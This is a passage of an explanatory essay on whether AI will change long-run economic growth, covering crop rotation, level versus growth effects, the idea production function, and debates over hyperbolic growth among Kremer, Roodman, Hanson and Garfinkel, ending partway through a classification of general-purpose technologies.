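# Is AI different from earlier technologies in ways that matter for growth forecasts?

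## The claim that AI is one more invention, and the objection to it

A growth forecast estimates how fast an economy's output will rise, usually as a percentage a year. To forecast a few months ahead, forecasters can watch orders, wages and interest rates. For forecasts decades ahead, they have little except history and theory, and most start from history. New technology has raised living standards at a fairly regular pace for a long time, so they expect that it will probably continue to do so. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that inference less certain. Some people who study the question expect AI to lift growth a little for a while, and others think it could make growth many times faster. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI is the same sort of thing as earlier technologies.

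The argument that AI is one more invention rests on the record of economic growth. Crop rotation, metallurgy, steam, electricity and computers were all transformative. Yet in the countries with the most advanced economies, known as the technological frontier, output per person has grown at near 2% a year for about 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer produced a lasting increase in that rate. Tom Davidson, who reviewed the record in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes growth of income per person in the frontier countries as roughly constant since 1900, and perhaps slowing over the previous twenty years.

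On this view, AI will help keep growth on its existing trend, as earlier inventions did. Those inventions account for much of the 2% growth in output per person, which would have slowed without them. So someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity should forecast about 2%, because that is how fast output per person grew while electricity was spreading. AI's usefulness to scientists is not a strong reason to forecast more. Computers also helped scientists, by doing calculations nobody could do by hand and making the research literature easy to reach, and the growth trend did not change.

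### Crop rotation

Crop rotation is a good case to examine closely because historians have yields and acreages for it. The best-known version is the Norfolk four-course rotation, in which a field carries wheat, turnips, barley and clover in successive years. Economics Observatory's *What role has farming played in Britain’s long-term economic development?* says it replaced an older three-field system of cereals and fallow, which is land left unplanted for a year. Under the three-field system, about a third of the arable land lay fallow at any time.

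Farmers had good reasons for leaving land idle. Mark Overton gives two main ones in *Agronomy and agricultural history in England*: farmers could clear perennial weeds during the fallow year, and soil bacteria had time to build up the nitrates that cereals need. The new crops did both jobs while also producing fodder. Turnips have large leaves that smother weeds, and a farmer who planted them in rows could hoe between them. Clover has bacteria on its roots that take nitrogen from the air and leave it in the soil for the next cereal crop. Livestock ate both crops, and their manure returned much of the nitrogen to the fields.

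In one model that Overton cites, the rotation produces over 60% more cereal than an equal area split between permanent arable and permanent pasture, with no fodder crops. That figure is calculated, not measured before and after the change, but records from Norfolk show a rise of similar size. Wheat yields there averaged 14 hectolitres a hectare between 1660 and 1739, and 21 in 1836. The rotation did not cause all of that rise, since farmers were also draining fields and spreading lime and marl. Economics Observatory reports an estimate by the economic historian Robert Allen that clover accounts for about half of the increase in crop yields between the 14th and the early 19th century.

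The Norfolk figures also show that the gain from converting land to the four-course rotation had nearly run out by 1836. A farm that follows the rotation exactly has half its land in grain, a quarter in turnips and a quarter in clover. In 1836 the county had 49% of its sown land in grain, 24% in turnips and 25% in clover, so there was almost no land left to convert. Wheat yields kept rising, to 27 hectolitres by 1854, but the shares of turnips and clover fell slightly, so the further rise most likely had another cause. Economics Observatory describes the possible causes: from about 1815 farmers began to buy fertiliser, as well as oil-seed cake for their cattle, and they invested heavily in drainage and machinery.

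The gains from planting fallow land were also limited. Fallow took up about 20% of England's arable area in the 1690s, 12% in the 1830s and 4% in the 1870s. The fall from 20% to 4% increased the planted area by a fifth and left farmers with hardly any more fallow to plant.

Crop rotation still raises yields. *How to harness the effects of exudates and microbes*, a recent review of research on how crops help one another, cites a study of Chinese farming in which rotated fields yielded 10% to 38% more than fields that grew one crop continuously, with an average of 20%. Rotation makes each year's harvest about a fifth larger than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't make harvests grow by a fifth every year. English yields are now about ten times their level of four centuries ago, according to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*, but their growth sped up only about a hundred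 years ago, long after rotation had become widespread. According to figures from Economics Observatory, plant breeders at publicly funded centres account for nearly half of the near-doubling of yields after the Second World War. Growing clover contributed nothing to the breeders' work, and people had to come up with each of these improvements separately.

Farming changed slowly even during the period many historians call the agricultural revolution. The Norfolk rotation took well over a hundred years to develop, and most farmers learned about the new crops from their neighbours. Overton estimates that wheat yields in England as a whole rose by about a quarter between 1700 and 1800 and by about half between 1800 and 1850. According to a review of his book in Reviews in History, the productivity of land rather more than doubled over those 150 years, with every improvement counted together.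 That is growth of about half a percent a year.

### Level effects and growth effects

Growth economists would say that crop rotation had a level effect, meaning that it made the economy permanently larger, rather than a growth effect, which would have made the economy grow faster permanently. The two are easy to confuse while a technology is spreading.

Suppose an invention raises output by 10% and takes ten years to spread. During those years it adds about 0.96 percentage points to annual growth (the tenth root of 1.10 is about 1.0096), so an economy that was growing at 2% grows at roughly 3%. By year eleven everyone who can use the invention is using it, and growth returns to 2%, though output remains 10% higher than it would have been without the invention. To keep growth near 3%, the economy would need another invention of the same size every decade, on top of the ones that already produce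 the 2%. If the same invention took a century to spread, as the Norfolk rotation did, it would add less than 0.1 points a year and would be hard to find in the statistics.

In year five, nobody could tell from the growth rate alone which kind of effect they were seeing. So a burst of growth from AI, if one came, would not settle the question for some time.

Economists usually measure technological progress by total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. According to Economics Observatory, it nearly doubled in British agriculture between the 1950s and the 1990s. Statisticians calculate its growth as the part of output growth that extra inputs do not explain, so it also includes the effects of better management and measurement errors.

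An economy that grows at a steady 2% a year is growing exponentially, and it doubles about every 35 years. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* defines exponential growth as growth in which each year's increase is proportional to the existing size. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. A level effect raises the growth rate of an exponential path only temporarily, so it does not produce superexponential growth, which needs something that keeps pushing the rate up.

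### Tractors and researchers

The objection to the "one more invention" view starts from the fact that every technology on the list left the work of inventing to people. Scott Alexander made this objection in *1960* (2019), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. The essay grew out of a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Alexander credits with most of its good ideas. Alexander calls the essay very speculative, especially the part about AI.

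For most of history, on his account, better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. This loop produces hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential and would reach infinity at a finite date. In his toy example, a population of 100 million in the year 1 takes a thousand years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million in 1500 and 800 million in 1750, and all the later doublings happen before the year 2000. No real population can become infinite, and the loop ended in the twentieth century because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose.

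Machines made up for some of the missing people. A tractor lets one farmer do the work of many, which is a little like having more farmers. But, Alexander writes, "tractors can't invent things." Population growth in earlier centuries had supplied ideas as well as labor, and machines replaced only the labor. Since then, societies have had no dependable way to turn wealth into more researchers, beyond sending more people to college. AI might provide one. Money would pay for more AI systems, which would do more research, and the research would make more money. Alexander does not think the systems would have to be much smarter than people for this to work. His argument does require the computing power available for research in a field to grow along with the money, and he expects some other bottleneck eventually.

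Davidson makes a similar point about work in general. In the Open Philanthropy summary, he imagines someone building a billion excellent laptops and giving them to the people who would gain most from them. Output rises, but a second billion helps less, and after ten billion another billion hardly matters, because each laptop needs a person to use it and the number of people is limited. If the builder could also make AI systems able to do anything a person can do with a laptop, that limit would disappear. Davidson's test case is what he calls explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years.

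Both arguments are about what would follow if AI could replace researchers or workers, and much depends on how completely it would have to replace them. A reader of Alexander's essay who works on energy storage argued that AI would make researchers more productive long before it did research on its own. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough. One assistant might double what a researcher gets done, he wrote, but "you can't give them two AIs and triple it," and hyperbolic growth requires that more money can always buy faster research.

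Another commenter, HALtheWise, thought the distinction made no difference, just as nobody cares whether a tractor helps farmers or replaces them. Farming still needs some people, but so few per tonne of food that their number no longer determines the size of the harvest, and the same could happen in research.

### The idea production function

The disagreement is easier to judge with the equation that growth economists use for research. They call it the idea production function:

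new technology per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, the amount of effective research done in the year by people or machines. A is the existing level of technology, which economists commonly measure by total factor productivity. λ (lambda) and β (beta) are elasticities or are derived from them. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

Lambda measures how much more new technology is produced when more researchers work at the same time. If lambda is 1, doubling the research effort produces twice as much new technology. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort produces only about 41% more, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way.

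Beta describes how much harder ideas become to find. To see this, divide both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of technology = R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next percentage point of progress harder to achieve, so research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 2 (values chosen here for round numbers), technology improves 2% a year when research effort rises 4% a year. This is how growth can stay at 2% while the number of researchers keeps rising. Davidson likewise observes that, with diminishing returns to the search for ideas, exponential population growth is consistent with constant growth in income.

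If every researcher in that example had an AI assistant that doubled their output but never improved, growth of technology would jump from 2% to 4%. The extra ideas would then raise A, making further ideas harder to find, and growth would start to fall. Half of the extra growth would be gone after about ten years and nearly all of it after fifty. Technology would end up about 41% above the path it would otherwise have followed, and would grow at 2% again. That would be an enormous gain, several times that of the invention in the earlier example, but still a level effect. Alexander's reply to the commenter holds up on this arithmetic, provided that the assistant doesn't improve.

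HALtheWise's rejoinder drops that proviso. He supposes that more research keeps reducing the number of people needed for each unit of research, so that one doubling follows another and R rises because A does. A third commenter, JPNunez, doubted that a better AI would be ready when the gains from the first one ran out. The energy-storage researcher replied that the same could be said of any technology that raises productivity, which is true and is essentially what the "one more invention" view claims. Neither of them had evidence on how much each generation of AI would speed up the making of the next. Whether such a loop would speed up or die away depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on what AI can do.

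In these terms the two sides differ about R. People who expect AI to follow the usual pattern assume that research effort will go on growing at about the speed at which societies train and pay researchers, with better tools arriving at the usual rate. Alexander and Davidson are asking what happens if R becomes something that money can buy without limit. Someone who has to judge a growth forecast can take the matter in pieces:

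1. Which stretch of history to extrapolate. The last 150 years point to about 2% a year, while a record of several thousand years includes long periods in which growth sped up.
2. What kind of technology AI is: a discrete invention like the Norfolk rotation, or one that changes how people invent.
3. Whether AI does research or only helps the people who do it.
4. Whether automated research would compound, or fade as ideas became harder to find.
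5. Which slow steps would hold automated research back however fast the rest became.
6. How much of any gain in research would reach the wider economy, and how soon. English farmers took more than a century to put turnips and clover on half their land in the county where the rotation did best.
7. What the makers of a published forecast have already assumed on each of these points.

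## Choosing which stretch of history to extrapolate

Since 1870, output per person in the leading countries has grown at about 2% a year, with no lasting change in the rate, so extrapolating from that period gives steady growth. Extrapolating from a record that starts in 10,000 BC gives growth that keeps getting faster, because the world economy once took more than a thousand years to double but doubled in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019.

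The 2% figure is growth in output per person in rich countries, whereas the long records cover total world output or population. David Roodman, who studied the long record for Open Philanthropy, points out that until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so the world economy grew mostly through population growth.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lays out a sensible argument for extrapolating from the short record, then challenges it. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World population growth was about 1% a year when he wrote, and it slows to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Countries catching up with the leading economies will slow down once they have caught up, as Japan did. Together these suggest that world economic growth will settle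 at 2.5% a year or less.

The long record looks very different. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates of world population going back a million years, and the growth rates below are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Population growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 0.0003% | about 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
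| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1600 to 1800 | 0.25% | about 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.59% | about 120 years |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.0% | about 67 years |
| 1960 to 1990 | 1.9% | about 37 years |

The early rows are based on very little evidence, but no one seriously doubts that population grew far faster in 1900 than in the Stone Age. If population had grown exponentially, the last column would show the same number in every row.

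### From more food to more ideas

Kremer explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to subsistence. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the one before, and population stops rising at a level that depends on technology. Kremer writes output as A × p^α × T^(1 − α), where A is technology, p is population, T is land and 1 − α is land's share of production. If output per person stays at subsistence, population is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If land's share is a third, which he calls a generous estimate, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology, such as better farming or metal tools, eventually raises population by about 3%.

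He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use each idea, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another farmer from using it. Economists call this nonrivalry. In Kremer's simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Since technology limits population, the growth rate of population is also proportional to population, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

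In this world, an ordinary invention has a growth effect. In Kremer's simple model, the invention from the earlier example, which raises output by 10%, feeds 33% more people (1.1 cubed). They have 33% more ideas, so technology then improves a third faster. In a modern economy, the same invention has only a level effect.

Ideas may also get harder to find, which β represents in the idea production function. With λ at 1 and β at 2, as in the earlier arithmetic, the 10% invention multiplies the growth rate of technology by 1.1³ ÷ 1.1² = 1.1, so growth is still 10% faster. Kremer works out the general case, following the economist Charles Jones. In the notation used here, the loop accelerates whenever λ is greater than β times land's share. With λ at 1, it therefore accelerates for any β below 3 if land's share is a third, and for any β below 10 if land's share is only a tenth, which Kremer also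 considers in a version with capital.

On this account, the older technologies did compound, through population. Clover in Norfolk, for example, helped feed some later inventors. This weakens the argument that AI will be ordinary because crop rotation and metallurgy were, since those technologies may have been part of an accelerating process in their own time.

The process depended on births keeping up with technology. Kremer's fuller model limits how fast population can grow. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, income per person starts to rise, and at higher incomes people have fewer children. He lists several reasons economists have proposed for this, including longer education and higher wages, which mean parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising children. Demographers call the change the demographic transition. Roodman reports that women had 4.97 children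 on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20, and that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

After the transition, the same 10% improvement in technology no longer increases the number of inventors. If β is 2 and research effort stays constant, technology then improves about 17% more slowly than it did before that improvement, because new ideas are harder to find. Rich societies have kept growth going mainly by putting a larger share of people into research.

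### The curve that ended in November 2026

Electrical engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to this acceleration long before Kremer explained it. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The engineers supposed people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so larger numbers might make them better at surviving. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and estimated by how much.

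Their best fit made the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. In the fitted formula, world population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until a final date. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The fit put the final date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and they announced it as Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years with the evidence of his day.

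The date is hard to take seriously as a forecast, and Kremer presumes it was a joke. But the curve stayed close to the actual population for a surprisingly long time. For 1990 the formula gives about 5.0 billion people, compared with 5.3 billion in Kremer's table. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway between the article and the date. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. A forecast of how large something will be can look accurate for decades after the acceleration behind it has ended, so an AI growth forecast that has been accurate so far could still be wrong about future growth.

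In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives a population of more than 1.5 trillion, but the world has about 8 billion people. The forecast failed because people started having fewer children. This shows that a change in one relationship can make a curve fail even after it has fitted two thousand years of data, but it doesn't show that the earlier acceleration was an illusion. Kremer's fuller model allows for the slowdown, but he built it more than twenty years after the slowdown began.

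### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested the loop in two ways. He first regressed population growth on population, using 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave long periods more weight than short ones, population accounted for 62% of the variation, and the slope was almost the same.

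This is good evidence that growth rose with population over the whole span, but weaker evidence that the relationship held steadily throughout, because most of the variation comes from the last few centuries. Any variable that rose at a similar time and in a similar way would also fit. Kremer also checked for a break in the relationship in 1800, at the start of the industrial revolution. He found none using all the data, but could find one when he ended the sample in 1960.

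His other test compares regions that had no contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the seas, which cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, because they could support more people from the start. By 1500, the larger regions did have more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced, and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and about 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, there would be a one in 24 chance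 of the four regions that were still inhabited falling into this order.

The comparison has an advantage over the regression, because the ranking doesn't depend on guesses about how many people lived in 5000 BC. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in climate, soil, crops and animals as well as in size. The magnitudes also don't fit very well. When Kremer set the productivity of research so that his model matched the Old World, the model gave the Americas a density of about 0.06 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimated figure. That productivity value was also about six times the one his regression implied. The comparison supports the idea that population mattered for invention, but it doesn't establish how much growth should accelerate as population rises.

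### Three growth modes or one curve

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits two million years of world output with three successive modes of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. The world economy grew by a factor of a few hundred during each mode, and each mode's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the mode before it.

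Hanson announced the work in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he put the doubling time of the current mode at 15 years. Multiplying by a hundred gives roughly 1,500 years for farming, and multiplying again gives 150,000 for hunting, which is the right order of magnitude for the population figures in the table. Dividing by a hundred gives about 55 days for the next mode. Hanson suggested in the announcement that a new mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. According to the paper's abstract, the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode that doubles in days might appear within the next century. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two transitions. A new mode would also arrive with little warning in Hanson's model, because growth stays steady until the new mode is large enough to notice.

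Roodman instead fits a single curve, with random shocks. In his model, the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output raised to a power B, plus a constant and a random disturbance. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is above zero. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data for 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. The random shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that kills a third of the population also removes the ideas those people would have had, which delays later growth.

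Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the fitted model. The real record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a close fit. Some simulated economies took off before 3000 BC, and others still hadn't by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance of never reaching it is about one in 10^69, but that probability comes from the equation and doesn't apply to the real world, where infinite output is impossible. Roodman treats the result as a sign of direction. In another version of his model, growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse.

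His most useful check for a forecaster was to refit the model using only the data available before each date, then compare its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Growth during the industrial revolution was therefore faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and random variation is a poor explanation for three high readings in a row. The four observations since 1990 were all low, so the model overpredicts growth in the years closest to the forecast.

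Roodman accepts this but adds that steady growth is harder to explain than it looks. Standard models produce it because economists assume that technology or labour grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Population growth might be the source of that rate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person held up. He concludes that the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration, or a move towards slower growth.

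### How good are the ancient numbers?

The most thorough critique of the long record is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). It examines what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel finds very little support for it. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend.

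His first objection is to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's main source is a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admit to some guesswork. They write that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Other series don't provide much of an independent check. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used data draw heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500. DeLong (1998), the source of Hanson's world output series, took his population figures from Kremer. As Hanson (2000) describes it, DeLong filled the gap in his income figures using a relationship between income and population growth observed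 from roughly 1850 to 1950. So the apparent accelerations of output and population in the ancient world rest largely on the same set of guesses.

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated after AD 1 depends on which estimates are used. McEvedy and Jones put world population in AD 1 at 170 million, and their figures show growth rising from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% between then and 1500. John Durand, another historian of population, gave a range for AD 1 with a midpoint of 300 million. If his midpoints for AD 1 and 1500 replace theirs, growth instead slows from 0.043% to 0.035%. Kremer also found his relationship in Durand's data, but with only five observations, most of them after 1500. He had also worried that McEvedy and Jones had built a theory into their numbers. He thought any such bias would work against his finding, because they describe population as rising after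 a major invention and then levelling off.

Garfinkel's second objection is that the data don't show a smooth acceleration even if one accepts them. He examined several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before, and found that the best-grounded ones were at least weakly in tension with smooth acceleration. He judged that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits at least as well. In the discussion that followed, he reported fitting Roodman's kind of equation to population up to 1700 and getting an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth.

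He also questions Kremer's model. When he estimates a key parameter from more recent data, the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth. Under the condition given above, with λ at 1 and land's share at a third, hyperbolic growth requires β to be below 3, and Roodman quotes an estimate of 3.1 from aggregate American data. Garfinkel thinks the model exaggerates the role of invention before modern times. Farmers also increased output by clearing more land, acquiring draught animals and adopting crops from elsewhere. If most of the growth came from these changes, larger populations may have mattered for reasons other than their ideas.

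Paul Christiano, whose conversation with Alexander led to the essay on tractors, accepted much of the criticism of the data but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 is enough to spoil the comparison on either side of that date. But he argued that throwing out a bad observation leaves people with the beliefs they held before seeing it, and also removes some of the evidence against continuous acceleration. A model with three separate exponentials has more numbers to adjust than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He thought the continuous curve did much better than the three exponentials after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry could take several centuries and wouldn't have to look like two neat exponentials joined together. He gave fossil fuels, literacy,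 institutions and organised science as reasons to think the modern economy works differently.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel's test assumed that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, a B of 1, but the curve runs to infinity with any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was about 0.5. He also wanted the model to specify how the random errors behave, since otherwise any curve can be made to fit by attributing the remaining differences to error. He conceded more on the main point. His own results for 1820 had suggested that growth accelerates in episodes, and he was willing to believe that those episodes are all in the past. But he didn't think that a history of steps justified forecasting steady growth. Hanson's steps lead to a mode in which output doubles in days, and if a still faster mode followed, the sequence would end in much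 the same place as the curve.

Garfinkel is more convincing about the shape of growth before 1500, because nobody has data that could settle it. But Roodman and Christiano are right that this doesn't restore the case for assuming constant growth, since on any reading of the history, growth has accelerated greatly at least once. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the feedback loop in his own arguments about AI, gave a fair summary in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, where his best guess is that the past is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

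Even over the short record, it is not settled that growth has been a steady 2% a year. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than by equal percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but only by 1% once it reaches 200. In his account the yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like Garfinkel's view than Roodman's. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts of productivity fit the additive pattern too. If they are right, extrapolating a constant percentage from the recent past already assumes a little acceleration, with each year's gain larger than the last.

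### What the old loop implies for AI

If money could buy AI researchers, output would feed back into invention again. Roodman gives a simple example of an economy that can reinvest in every input. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If the next generation reinvests the same share, each input gains four units instead of one and goes from 2 to 6, so output rises to 36. This kind of growth needs labour to expand along with the other inputs, which it has not done since the demographic transition.

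The historical feedback loop is a reason to take seriously the argument that AI could accelerate growth. Inventions that each look like one-off gains may have contributed to growth that accelerated for thousands of years. This history also weakens the claim that acceleration has never happened and therefore needs extraordinary evidence.

Roodman's model doesn't show that AI would restart the old feedback loop between population and invention. Every extra person in that loop could do all the work that invention then required, from noticing a problem in the field to trying out a remedy and teaching it to the neighbours. An AI system that did only some of that work would close only part of the loop. The model's date of 2047 also isn't an estimate of when AI will transform the economy. The model contains no information about AI, and the date would be much the same if nobody had invented the computer,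 provided that output had followed the same path. Anyone who expects AI to cause the transformation needs to base the timing on evidence about AI.

The feedback would also have to be strong enough. In Kremer's model, 1% better technology fed about 3% more people, which is why growth could accelerate even as ideas got harder to find. That figure comes from the share of land in a farming economy and has no bearing on computers. If 1% better technology led people to buy only 1% more AI research capacity, with λ at 1 and β at 2, research effort would rise in proportion to technology, but the difficulty of further progress would rise with the square of technology, so growth would slow down. Growth would hold steady if people bought 2% more capacity and speed up if they bought 3% more.

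## Deciding what kind of technology AI is

Money can buy research capacity in the form of AI only if AI can do research itself, and most technologies only help the people who do it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts technologies by their effect on growth. The four economists, from the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code from patterns in existing data, is like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. Alexander's argument about tractors depends on a fourth type, a machine that replaces the researcher.

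### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

The light bulb is an example of a discrete invention. Once cheap, reliable bulbs were on sale, workplaces gradually installed them. People could see their work better and had fewer accidents, so output per hour rose until every workplace had bulbs. Economists call this a level effect, because it raises the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. A forecaster can test another technology by asking whether it would still add to growth after everyone who could use it already had it. Even the bulb wasn't a purely discrete invention, because demand for lighting also led to central power stations.

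A dynamo turns motion into electricity. In older factories, a steam engine drove the machines through a system of belts. Sending the power through wires to electric motors usually wasted less energy, which gave owners a one-time gain even if they changed nothing else. Wires also let owners lay out their factories differently, and the new layouts raised output again. Baily and colleagues therefore consider the dynamo a general-purpose technology. Such a technology must be used across the economy, prompt further inventions, and keep improving.

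They describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Suppose a general-purpose technology leads to five inventions, one after another, each of which raises output by 10% over ten years. Growth is then about 3% a year instead of 2% for 50 years, and output ends up 61% higher than it would have been without them. The faster growth lasts only as long as new uses and improvements keep coming.

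The microscope is their example of an invention of a method of invention, which makes research more productive. Such an invention may improve observation, analysis, communication or the organisation of research. Their other examples include the printing press, the telescope, General Electric's corporate laboratory, the personal computer and machine learning. They expect a tool like this to produce a sustained increase in growth because it makes later discoveries easier.

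Whether the increase is permanent depends on β, which describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is zero, a microscope that doubles research productivity permanently doubles the growth rate of technology. If λ is 1 and β is 2, the extra growth fades, as it did with the AI assistant that never improved. Growth would stay at 4% instead of 2% only if new tools doubled research productivity again about every eighteen years, on top of the usual 4% annual rise in research effort. So if ideas become harder to find, a single microscope also has a level effect, though possibly a very large one.

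### General-purpose technologies and the 2% trend

The term "general purpose technology" comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, published as a journal article in 1995. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth, with the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past examples and semiconductors as a likely example from their own time. They defined such a technology as one that is widely used, has room for technical improvement, and, as it improves, makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it.

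The definition of a general-purpose technology has included making research more productive from the start, so that effect alone is not a reason to expect AI to be exceptional. Electric motors and computer chips also gave engineers in other industries more to work with.

The same work gives a reason for slow progress. If the makers and users of a general-purpose technology deal with each other only through arm's-length sales, both will innovate "too little, too late", because part of the benefit of each side's improvements goes to the other, and each has trouble predicting what the other will develop. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, modelled what happens when industries adopt such a technology one at a time. In their model, the economy goes through a series of two-phase cycles before it reaches a period of sustained growth.

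Baily and colleagues list sixteen general-purpose technologies, adapted from a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The list begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, iron and printing. Seven of the sixteen first had an impact in the late nineteenth century or later: the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, mass production, lean production, the computer and the internet. Throughout that period, output per person at the technological frontier grew at about 2% a year. General-purpose technologies are therefore the normal source of trend growth, and knowing only that AI is another one gives a forecaster no strong reason to predict growth above or below the trend.

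A technology can pass all three tests for decades without a visible rise in growth. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity and information technology, which they thought were perhaps the two most important general purpose technologies so far. Productivity growth slowed in both eras, and slowed more in the information technology era. They still saw reasons for optimism about the twenty-first century, because information technology was continuing to spread and its price was falling very fast. Twenty years later, Baily and colleagues describe productivity growth as modest even though smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning are all mature.

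### Hybrid corn and other ways of inventing

Baily and colleagues trace the phrase "invention of a method of invention" to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925, citing the economic historians David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg. Zvi Griliches made the idea famous among economists in 1957 with his work on hybrid corn. Corn is a helpful example because it comes from farming, like crop rotation, but is a different type of technology.

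Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, use plant breeding to explain the difference. Breeders had mainly looked for better ways to make plants self-fertilise, which gave them more and more specialised varieties. Then they learned that hybrids could outperform these plants and worked out rules for producing hybrids. Double-cross hybridisation, which Griliches wrote about, gave breeders a procedure for making many new varieties, each for a different locality, and they could use the approach on other crops.

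Unlike the Norfolk rotation, hybridisation helped breeders produce new seed for decades, but it didn't set off runaway growth in farming or anywhere else. People still had to choose the lines, make the crosses and wait for the plants to grow. The method was also of little use in fields such as engine design.

Cockburn and colleagues classify technologies by whether people can use them in many fields and, separately, by whether they change how people invent.

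- Industrial robots do neither, since they carry out fixed tasks in production.
- Robots that sense and react to their surroundings, such as self-driving vehicles, may find uses across the economy but don't do much to change research.
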